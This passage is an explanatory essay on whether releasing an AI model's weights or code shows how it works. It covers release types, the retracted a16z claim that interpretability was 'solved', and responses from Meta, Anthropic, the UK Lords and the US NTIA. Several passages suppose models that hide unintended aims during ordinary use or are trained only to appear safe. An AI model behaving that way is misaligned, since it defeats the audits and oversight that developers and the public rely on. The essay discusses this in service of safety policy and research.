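# Does publishing an AI model's code or weights show how it works?

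## What is published when a model is "open", and what would it mean to understand it?

An AI model is loosely called "open" when its developer lets anyone download it instead of only letting customers use it over the internet. The download may contain the code alone, the trained model, or the trained model along with the data and programs that produced it. Advocates of open AI, including investors and technology executives, have argued that such a model is transparent because outsiders can inspect it, as programmers inspect open-source software, and find out how it works and whether it is safe. People use both "open" and "transparent" to mean several different things, so judging this argument requires defining them first.

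### From training data to output

Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks, which are long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, receives some numbers, multiplies each by a corresponding number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes on the result. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and −4 and a rule that turns any negative total into zero. Given the inputs 3 and 1, it computes 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 and passes on 2. Given 1 and 1, it gets −2 and passes on 0. The weights stay the same, but the neuron's activation, the intermediate number it produces for a particular input, changes.

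Programmers write the architecture: how many layers there are, how they connect, which rule the neurons apply. They do not write the weights. Those start out as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network an example, say the opening of a sentence, and measures how badly the network predicted what came next. This error is the loss, L. For every weight w the program then works out how the loss would change if w rose slightly (the derivative ∂L/∂w) and moves the weight a small step the other way:

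new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over an enormous body of data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in practice. Developers gather and filter the data, "pre-train" the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then refine the result in "post-training", for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. During training, the network comes to detect patterns, such as edges in the early layers of an image model and faces in the deeper ones. Programmers don't specify which patterns it detects or where in the network this happens.

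The weights stay fixed after training ends. When someone uses a language model, a computer splits their text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the layers and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The code can be short, and much of it is similar across models. Nearly everything specific to a given model is in its weights. Activations exist only while the model is running and differ for every input, so nobody could publish them all. But anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can produce the activations for any input they choose.

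### What each kind of release contains

The most restricted arrangement is black-box access, in which people can only send inputs and read outputs. GPT-6.2 Astra is a current example. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, customers reach it through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that customers of a closed service may be using more than a model alone. Hidden instructions, filters, web search and sometimes other models can stand between the text box and the model, and the customer sees only the final output.

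A developer can instead publish the weights. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight if the release includes the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits up text, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Developers usually don't release the training data or training code. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few similar learned numbers), of which the model uses about 104 billion, under 4 per cent, each time it runs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. The two therefore differ mainly in the values of their parameters, and a programmer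 comparing their code would learn little about the difference.

A fully open model also comes with its training data and the code that produced it. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the research institute Ai2, describes five such models, released on 30 November 2026. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Pre-training the smallest took about a day on one machine with eight chips, and training the largest took about a week on sixteen such machines. A university laboratory could repeat the smaller runs, but it could not train a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about a thousand times as large as the biggest Olmicro, even if Moonshot released everything.

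Two more terms apply across these levels. "Open code" means published program text for running or training a model. Without the weights, the code will run but will not behave like the model. "White-box access" means the ability to read and alter weights and activations. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, and so does anyone a developer privately grants it to.

People have long disagreed about whether open-weight models should be called "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set out its position in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, whose approval InfoQ (2024) reported in November. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that they receive the materials needed to modify it. Those materials are the parameters,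 the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data themselves are a partial exception. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that the law lets them pass on. They must say where to get data that are public, or that others can obtain (perhaps for a fee). They must describe in detail any data that nobody may share, such as medical records.

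| Part | Black-box access | Open weights | Open Source AI Definition | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Code to run the model | No | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Training code | No | Usually no | Required | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually no | Required where shareable; otherwise a source or full description | Yes |
| Checkpoints from training | No | Usually no | Optional | Yes |

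Few prominent releases meet this standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, all built largely for research. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their licence terms. A later review of sixteen notable open releases, in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found none that included the data recipe the definition calls for.

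### Four meanings of "transparent"

Someone who calls a model transparent may mean only that the developer has disclosed its parts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the word in this sense in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, where he complains that open-weight models are not transparent. His examples are a regulator who wants to know how far the training data favour white men, and a scientist who wants to know whether the data contained the answers to a benchmark. Neither can inspect the data, and publishing them would meet both complaints. But Marcus starts from an intuition about ordinary software that goes well beyond disclosure: "If you want to know how something works, you look at the code."

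Transparency can also mean that others can reproduce the result. People who have only a model's weights can run it but cannot recreate it, whereas Olmicro's users can do both. Even when every ingredient is published, the recreated model may not closely match the original. The Open Source Initiative concedes that training is hard to replicate reliably, even for the original developers, and its definition does not require full reproducibility. Successfully reproducing a model would still not help a laboratory understand how it works.

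Black-box access allows some testing, and much of what the public knows about commercial models comes from sending them questions. Michaelov and colleagues identify three weaknesses in such tests. First, the provider may change the model between tests. Performance at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Second, the tester cannot separate the model from the product around it. Third, the tester sees text but not probabilities. To test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, one can give it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something, then check whether it rates "leaves" as more likely than "water". The model's top choice may be neither word, so the tester needs the probabilities to compare them. Open weights remove all three obstacles for anyone with the hardware,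 but testers still have to devise the tests, and the results will not show behaviour that no tester thought to provoke.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a model means understanding its internal computation. Someone who understood it could say which steps turned an input into an output, predict from those steps how the model would handle new kinds of input, and say what would change if a given part were altered. They could also tell whether training had given the model an aim that doesn't show in ordinary use. Forecasting a model's performance doesn't require this understanding. Ai2 predicted the average benchmark score of the largest Olmicro model to within 0.3 points from the scores of the four smaller ones, and nobody had to know how any of them solves a single problem. Understanding can also be partial, since a researcher may explain one behaviour well and be unable to explain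 the rest.

Michaelov and colleagues consider research into a model's mechanisms separately. They judge closed models insufficient for it and open-weight models sufficient "sometimes", because some questions also require the training data or code. They are judging only whether researchers have what they need to begin, not what they would find. Even the Open Source Initiative, which exists to promote openness, describes the behaviour of large language models as "often unpredictable and inexplicable", and it does not exempt the models that meet its definition.

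### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'*, by the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), identifies three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides a system to protect a business or to stop people gaming it. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code, let alone judge a statistical model. The third is a mismatch between how these systems compute, by optimising over very many quantities at once, and how people reason and look for meaning. This mismatch was already present in her examples, a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits, which were small by present standards.

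Publication removes secrecy only about what the developer publishes; an open-weight release can leave the training data secret. Publication does not give anyone technical skill, but it lets people who have the skill examine the model and report to those who lack it. Most users of open-source software benefit in this way from code they will never read. Publication does not remove the mismatch. The developer's own engineers face it too, even though nothing about the model is secret from them and they have as much skill as anyone, so disclosure is not enough for understanding.

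### The argument in two forms

Stated with its premises in the open, the argument that publication makes a model transparent has a strong form:

1. The developer has published the model's code and weights.
2. The code and weights determine what the model does with any input.
3. Whoever holds everything that determines a system's behaviour can see how the system works and what it aims at.
4. Therefore a published model is one that people understand.

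A model's code and weights determine its behaviour, apart from random choices in picking tokens and small differences between machines. But having what determines an answer does not always reveal the answer. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, and players have had the rules for centuries without knowing whether White can. Having the weights might still be enough to understand a neural network if they were easy to read, but they come without labels or comments, and one weight means little apart from the others. Anyone who claims that publishing a model's code and weights shows how it works would need to show that some method gets from the numbers to an explanation, and that it works on the model in question.

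The weak form claims less:

1. Some ways of studying a model require reading and altering its weights and activations.
2. Publishing the weights lets anyone with the skill and the hardware do so.
3. Therefore publication lets outsiders study a model in ways that black-box access rules out.

This conclusion is sound, and the comparison by Michaelov and colleagues supports it. The hardware condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a model of 2.8 trillion parameters will not run on a researcher's desktop machine. The conclusion also does not show that anyone has done the research, or that it would succeed. Nor does it show that the release has to be public, since a developer can give chosen outsiders white-box access under contract.

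## Who has argued that openness makes AI models transparent?

The strong form of the argument says that publishing a model is enough for people to understand it, which is true only if someone has found a way to interpret the weights. In autumn 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told both the American government and the British Parliament that the AI industry had found one. A partner at the firm later admitted that this was untrue. Other advocates of open AI have mostly claimed less, but they also call published models "transparent", so it takes some care to tell how much each is claiming.

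### "Solved"

The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen submitted the earliest of its statements to the US Senate on 24 October 2023. He wrote that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, "ensuring the integrity of open source code models". The statement was for one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings where executives, researchers and campaigners advised senators. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Andreessen among the speakers on innovation.

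"Black box" here describes the model itself, not the customer's access to it. It means that nobody, including the engineers who hold the weights, can explain how the model reaches its answers. Andreessen was claiming that the industry could now do so.

The firm and its allies then repeated the claim, in slightly different words, in an open letter to President Biden about the executive order on AI he had just signed. McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed the letter, complained in *Open Source AI* that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source development. According to the letter, advocates of safety rules often allude to the "black box" nature of AI models, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reproduces the sentence. The page accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky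 and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the race to superhuman AI and so have their own reasons to attack the firm.

The signers included Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, with perhaps ten others. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had the most scientific authority among them. In his own account of the letter, McNamara, who supported it, praises open-source AI as a place where people can find and fix biases and vulnerabilities, but he doesn't say that anyone had solved the black-box problem. He seems to have taken a weaker argument from the letter than the one it contained.

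Andreessen Horowitz used the same sentence in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee inquiry. Much of the submission was the firm's American text with the nationality changed. For example, the firm wrote that the UK's place as a "technological beacon" was at stake, where its American version had America's. The editing was hasty and left in a claim that it was no hyperbole to call "America's AI leadership" crucial.

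The claim came before the Senate again on 6 December 2023, at the eighth Insight Forum, which dealt with the risks of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Casado together with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of those risks, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has warned of them for longer. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, used the same verb as Andreessen, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

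Casado's statement also shows why the firm needed the sentence. He begins with ordinary software, arguing that anyone can read open-source code, that "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" check each line for flaws, and that the community repairs what it finds. In closed systems, he says, a flaw may go unnoticed for a long time. He concludes that open scrutiny makes software safe and "overbearing regulations unnecessary". He then raises the objection that the reasoning of AI models is not "explainable".

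The objection is serious for Casado because, if it is right, people who inspect an open model can read the program that runs it but can't tell from the unlabelled weights how the model works. He therefore has to say that someone has solved the problem. Without that claim, his paragraph would apply only to software. With it, he can hold the strong form's premise that whoever has everything that determines a system's behaviour can see how the system works.

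To support the premise, the firm would have needed to name a method for using a model's weights to explain how it works. It would have needed to show that the method worked on models like those people were using in 2023 and explained enough of their behaviour to rule out the flaws that worried the senators. It would also have needed to define "integrity", since a model can be exactly the file its developer published and still behave badly. Even then, a developer could have applied the same method to a closed model in its own laboratory, so openness would only have allowed outsiders to apply it too.

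### Which advances?

Neither Casado nor the signatories of the letter to Biden named the advances they had in mind. One candidate is a result that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2023. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits a model's activations into simpler parts, to find features with recognisable meanings in a language model with a single layer. If this was the advance, Casado and the signatories generalised from a toy model to an entire industry's products.

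Casper (2024), an interpretability researcher, partly blamed Anthropic for the policy claim that interpretability was solved. In *EIS XIII*, he reviewed a later paper in which the company had applied the technique to a much larger model. He had made ten predictions about what the paper would and would not achieve, and he judged that it had managed only the three easiest achievements. It showed that researchers could find features relevant to safety, but not that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour better than with existing methods. He complained that the company and its staff still promoted each such paper as a breakthrough, and he thought this publicity seemed to have led to the policy claim.

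Most readers who replied to Casper sided with Anthropic. One pointed out that Chris Olah, who led the work, had just told the *New York Times* that "lots of other challenges" remained, and concluded that "this error is on a16z, not Anthropic". Casper called the replies basically fair, but still thought that officials who believe a problem is solved must have got the idea from somewhere, and that researchers should write defensively with such readers in mind.

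The paper he was reviewing appeared in May 2024, months after the Senate statements, so only Anthropic's earlier work could have misled anyone at Andreessen Horowitz. No public document shows what Andreessen or Casado had read. Anyone who read the details of the October 2023 work would have learned that it concerned a one-layer model.

### The retraction

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the procedures a network has learned. Lovely's *Lies and deception* (2024), an article on the firm's lobbying against a California AI bill, quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes him as saying that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known" it was false.

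As an interpretability researcher, Nanda has at least as much reason to exaggerate the field's success as to play it down, although a sceptic might discount his view because his employer sells access to closed models. Researchers at competing companies have agreed with him. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each acknowledged something similar.

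Two of the people behind the claim, Casado and Carmack, later acknowledged that it was wrong. Casado did so when pressed. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and explained that he "hadn't proofread" the letter before signing, adding that the issue did not matter much to him. A signature on an open letter may mean that a person supports the cause, but it is weak evidence that they checked the letter's claims, even when they are as technically able as Carmack.

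Several months after Casado retracted the claim, Lovely found that he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Neither Casado nor the firm answered a request for comment. Lovely's article calls the claim a lie. The concessions show that the claim was false and that Casado knew this by 2024, but not what he believed in December 2023, although Nanda's point that any researcher should have known better counts somewhat against him.

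The official record appears not to have been corrected. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct it with either government. They are hostile to the firm, and they could have missed a private letter to an official. But Casado's statement on Schumer's Senate website still includes the sentence, with no note that he has withdrawn it.

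The retraction doesn't affect other parts of the firm's case. Later in the same statement, Casado argues that open models give academics the freedom to "analyze, adapt, and enhance" them, and that universities without the money to train large models would otherwise be shut out of research on them. This weaker form of the argument doesn't depend on anyone having solved the black-box problem. If anything, it is in tension with the black-box sentence, because academics have more to find out when models are poorly understood.

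### Safer because more people can look

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in July 2024 alongside a new release of the company's Llama models. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that open-source AI should be much safer with regard to unintentional harm because the systems "are more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". He added that open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason.

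The weak form of the claim, that open models are "more transparent" than closed ones, is right, because someone who can run a model privately, alter it and read its activations knows more about it than a customer of a closed service. Zuckerberg draws a larger conclusion, that this transparency helps protect against unintentional harm, in which he includes both AI's influence on the billions of people who will use it and "most of the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". Many of those scenarios involve a model with an aim that its developers did not intend and did not notice. Scrutiny can protect against that only if outsiders can find such an aim in a model that behaves well in ordinary use, before it does damage. Zuckerberg would need evidence that they can, and the record of open-source software provides it only if models resemble software in the relevant way.

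A year later Zuckerberg had become more cautious about releasing models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that he now expected superintelligence to bring new safety risks and thought the company should choose its releases accordingly. This is consistent with the claim about scrutiny, since published models could be easier to study even if some models are too dangerous to publish. But it suggests that he no longer expected wide scrutiny alone to ensure the safety of the most capable systems.

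Some supporters of openness can make their case without claiming that it makes models transparent. The scientists, engineers, campaigners and others who signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* call for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science". They hope to speed up understanding of the risks by enabling independent research, and to increase public scrutiny by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large systems. Because they present understanding as something that research might produce, they need to show only that researchers outside the companies learn useful things when they have better access.

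### "We can't see inside the model"

In July 2025, the same week that Zuckerberg announced his caution, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was asked on a podcast whether open models might take his customers. Singju Post's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) gives the transcript. Amodei answered that open source does not work the same way in AI as it has in other fields, "primarily because with open source you can see the source code of the model". With AI, he said, "we can't see inside the model", which is why people often say "open weights" instead.

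Taken literally this is wrong, since anyone who downloads the weights can look at every one of them. Amodei evidently meant that looking at the weights does not tell a person what reading source code tells a programmer, which directly denies the strong form. But a little later he said that Anthropic was increasingly offering through cloud services "many of the things that you can do when you see the weights". It already let customers fine-tune models (train them further on their own data) and was looking at ways to let customers investigate activations. So he accepted that there are things to learn inside a model, and argued that a company can let customers learn some of them without publishing anything.

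His remark doesn't show that closed models are better understood. Anthropic's engineers have Claude's weights, but those are as hard to read as any other model's. In an essay on interpretability, Amodei himself treats opacity as a problem of AI models generally, and he credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to work out what happens inside them. He thinks the old view that this could never be done was wrong, which is a much weaker claim than saying the problem is solved.

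The access Amodei offered is also weaker than having the weights, because the seller decides which activations a customer may see and on what terms. To show that publication adds nothing for research, he would need to show that outsiders could do the same experiments through Anthropic's interface, including ones whose results might embarrass Anthropic. He did not claim this, and in the interview he was mostly talking about competition. He said that whether a model was open was a "red herring" and that he cared only whether it was better than his own.

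### The open letter of July 2026

The debate became much larger in the summer of 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter in reply. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its first 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed an updated copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, but not Anthropic.

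Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own technology. The signatories make more modest claims about safety than any Andreessen Horowitz had made to the Senate, and they don't say that anyone has solved the black-box problem. They write that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time", while closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test the models society relies on, and they cite open-source software as support, as Casado and Zuckerberg did.

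In the letter's account, outsiders examine a model's behaviour. This is the weak form of the argument, and an undemanding version of it, because people can examine a closed model's behaviour too. Open weights make such testing more reliable, as Michaelov and colleagues argued, and also let testers look inside the model, although the signatories say little about that. To support their claim, the signatories would need cases in which people with the weights found faults that paying customers of a closed service had missed or could not have found. They would also need some reason to think that repairs reach the people running the model. This is a difficulty for them, because they concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

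One complaint about closed models is that they can fail in ways outsiders don't detect. An open-weight model can too, if nobody tries the input that triggers the failure, but publishing the weights gives more people the chance to try it.

Amodei replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models. His main worries are authoritarian governments with superior AI and the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he said that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that researchers are among those who benefit. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for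 some uses.

He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. He also noted that it is hard to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release.

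The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories had written that open weights "allow" people to develop safeguards and that openness "may be" an important path to safety, so he was partly answering a stronger claim than they had made. His example is also about what people might do with a model rather than what they can find out about it. He did not dispute that outsiders can examine an open-weight model's behaviour and find its vulnerabilities, and he did not repeat his remark from the previous year about being unable to see inside models.

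Amodei proposed mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, instead of a general rule for or against openness. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), and their results would determine whether open models are more dangerous. The proposal depends on testers being able to detect these risks in models that nobody fully understands. This is hard to do for alignment risks, and Amodei needs to show that it is possible as much as Zuckerberg needs to support his claim about scrutiny.

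### Who gains

Each side in this exchange has money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which Lovely describes as a 43-billion-dollar firm, invests in AI start-ups, and start-ups gain from models they can use and modify cheaply. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the firm expects cheap open tools to become the basis of AI development by start-ups and researchers. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run models, whoever made them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was the best approach for Meta's business as well as for the world.

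Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models it keeps closed. In the 2025 interview, Amodei confirmed that most of its sales came through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, pointed out that those companies could switch to an open-weight model if one were good enough. Amodei replied that open models are not free, because somebody has to pay to run them. A year later, in the reply to the letter, he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and wrote that this "has never been my goal". He does support, among other measures, tighter limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. These would also slow down Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

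Financial interests don't explain everyone's opinion. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they have closed models to protect. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but the evidence has to be judged separately. The black-box claim was false because no one had the method, regardless of what the firm stood to gain from it.

### When weights are not enough

The Open Source Initiative, which sells no models, thought the companies had asked for too little. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, published on its website in September 2026, Katie Steen-James welcomes the companies' support for open weights but qualifies their letter's definition of open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, "inspect", modify and run. For someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain output, or whether to trust it, the weights give "some insight",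 she writes, but without the training code and information about the training data "you can't fully inspect the model".

She illustrates what the additional material makes possible with a study of Olmo, a family of fully open models from Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it as training continued, which nobody could do with weights alone. The study is good evidence for a more demanding version of the weak form, in which answering some questions about a model requires its data and training history as well.

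The study shows how a model picks up and loses a fact over many rounds of training, but it does not explain why the finished model gave a user a particular answer, which is the question Steen-James began with. If she means that the user could find out by having the code and the data too, she is relying on the strong form with more parts published. Like Casado, she would then need a method for turning those parts into an explanation. Her own organisation does not seem to think one exists yet, since it says the behaviour of large language models is often "inexplicable".

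## How have legislators and officials treated the argument?

The House of Lords committee that received Andreessen Horowitz's claim about the black-box problem also heard from a safety engineer, who said he would learn nothing from a model's weights. The committee agreed with the engineer in its own description of how the models work. Like the Lords, American and European officials mostly credited open models with being easier to examine, without concluding that publishing a model reveals how it works. However, the EU's legislators wrote into law a kind of transparency that a developer can achieve even if no one understands its model.

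### The House of Lords inquiry

In 2023 the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee examined how large language models would develop over the next three years and what the British government should do about them. OpenUK, an industry body for people and companies working with open technology, answered that the models would become increasingly open, "creating transparency and trust". OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)*, dated 13 November 2023, lists among the benefits a better response to security flaws, because "many eyes make bugs shallow". That proverb is about source code, and OpenUK applied it to models without addressing what reviewers could find in a file of weights. It was more careful about training data, which it thought people would understand only if the developer also released the data under an open licence.

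Much of OpenUK's submission to the Lords concerns licensing. Although OpenUK had been Meta's partner in the release of Llama 2, it said the model was not open source because its licence restricts commercial use. It did consider Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to be open source. OpenUK feared that one rule for everything called "open" would be like one law for lorries, cars and bicycles. In OpenUK's view, transparency depended on what a developer released and on what terms.

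Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai, had made a similar case in person on 8 November. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him calling open source a useful "means of creating transparency around the technology", since it lets many people examine a model, test it in different settings and offer fixes. When Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie pressed him on how much a developer had to release, he would not name a minimum. He thought developers could open their code and data "without making them available", for instance by letting outsiders examine them through an API. If he was right, developers can provide at least some of the transparency he wanted without publishing their code or data.

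Later in the session, Draief said that some companies train models to appear safe, and that the guard rails break soon after deployment "and we do not know why". He argued for more testers with better access, which is the weak form of the argument, and didn't claim that testers could explain everything they found.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, saw little use in a model that is "open but is so complex that you cannot make any sense of it", and said he had no wish to look at "2 million or 2 billion neuron weightings". He would rather have information relevant to a particular risk, such as whether the training data resemble the cases the model will be used on. If they do, the model should be relatively free of bias, and if they don't, the user has a reason to worry.

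McDermid also gave an example from his own work of what it means to understand a system. He was among those asked to investigate after Britain's air traffic control system shut down in 2014. The designers found the bug in 45 minutes because they had built the software so that people could analyse it. If they had just switched the system back on, it would have failed again in the same way. He said engineers need to be able to diagnose faults in language models in this way too, but he did not think anybody knew how.

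Adriano Koshiyama's company, Holistic AI, audits AI systems, and he had earlier carried out audits for a British government body as an academic. He told the committee that open-source models were "much easier in general" to audit, mostly because the auditor already had the materials and did not have to negotiate with a company's developers and IT staff. This is a real advantage in getting access to a system, but it does little to explain how the system works. Koshiyama also said that academics had repeatedly found racial, gender and age bias in facial recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them.

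The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) accepts the usual description of these models as a "black box" and makes no exception for open models. It lists the difficulty of interpreting black-box processes among the reasons for doubting how soon anyone should use the models in places like critical national infrastructure, although the committee thought some improvement within three years was highly likely. The peers had read Andreessen Horowitz's evidence, since they quote its warning against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, but they evidently did not accept what the firm said about the black box.

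They say less about transparency. They cite Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who thinks openness improves it, and reproduce a scale from one of her papers on which fully closed models have "low auditability" and downloadable ones have "high auditability" and "low risk control". Their conclusions on open and closed models are about competition. They wanted the government to encourage a mixture of both and to avoid rules that would stifle developers of low-risk open models. The minister responsible for AI, Viscount Camrose, had told them he would be "very much in favour" of open models if their abilities could stay as they were, but he worried about how malicious people might use the next generation.

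### The American consultation

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the US Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation that campaigns for civil liberties, sent one of them. CDT (2024) began with the saying about eyeballs and bugs, as OpenUK had, but qualified it. It wrote that a model's weights are "not directly human-readable" and that people usually want to find harmful behaviour in a model, which is different from a security hole in code. CDT concluded that some of the old assumptions about openness and security might not hold for AI, and called for more study.

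Its main argument for weights was that they allow better audits. It cited a study in which researchers gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English, a bias that did not show in tests for overt racism. But the researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4, because one required the probabilities of a whole list of adjectives and OpenAI's API supplied probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They had found a serious fault through black-box access, but without those probabilities they could not study it as fully as they had in other models.

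CDT then described what auditors can do with white-box access. They can, for example, calculate which parts of a prompt most influenced an output, and search more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour. CDT overstated its case when it wrote that closed models can be audited only by black-box methods. A developer can give an auditor the weights in private. CDT's better argument for making weights public was that a developer who controls access also chooses the auditors. More than 300 researchers had signed a letter complaining that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some kinds of testing.

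Two days before filing its comments, CDT joined Mozilla and other organisations and scholars in a letter to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. By CDT's account, they warned that broad rules against open models could leave "critical safety issues" neglected. OpenAI told NTIA in its comment that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, and that it could do so partly because people reach the model through its API. Publishing weights lets outsiders see more of a model, but the developer gives up this way of seeing how people use it.

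NTIA officials accepted much of the argument about audits. Their July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, says that access to weights is "necessary for most useful testing" but not enough on its own for more exhaustive testing. It says data and source code are important too.

The second half of that judgement seems too strong, since the researchers who found GPT-4's bias about death sentences didn't have the model's weights. The judgement also doesn't establish that the public needs weights, and the officials themselves mention giving them to vetted researchers as an alternative. Their argument for wide release is that it makes it easier for neutral outsiders to check a developer's own safety tests.

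The officials come close to the strong form of the argument in one sentence of the report, where they write that having many open models makes it easier for people "to understand how models are developed and function". But they also name interpretability as a research field that open weights can advance, which implies that people don't yet fully understand how models work. And they warn that outside evaluation may be hard to organise, partly because of "the lack of ability to articulate how models can fail".

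NTIA found too little evidence to say that restricting access to models was warranted, or that it never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, with restrictions if necessary. To collect evidence, the government could require developers to submit to audits and make disclosures, whether or not they had published their weights. NTIA said that restrictions could harm research. It also recognized that evidence of a danger might appear only after a developer had released the model. This limits what public scrutiny can do for safety, because outsiders can't examine the weights until they are released.

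### The EU's exemption for open-source models

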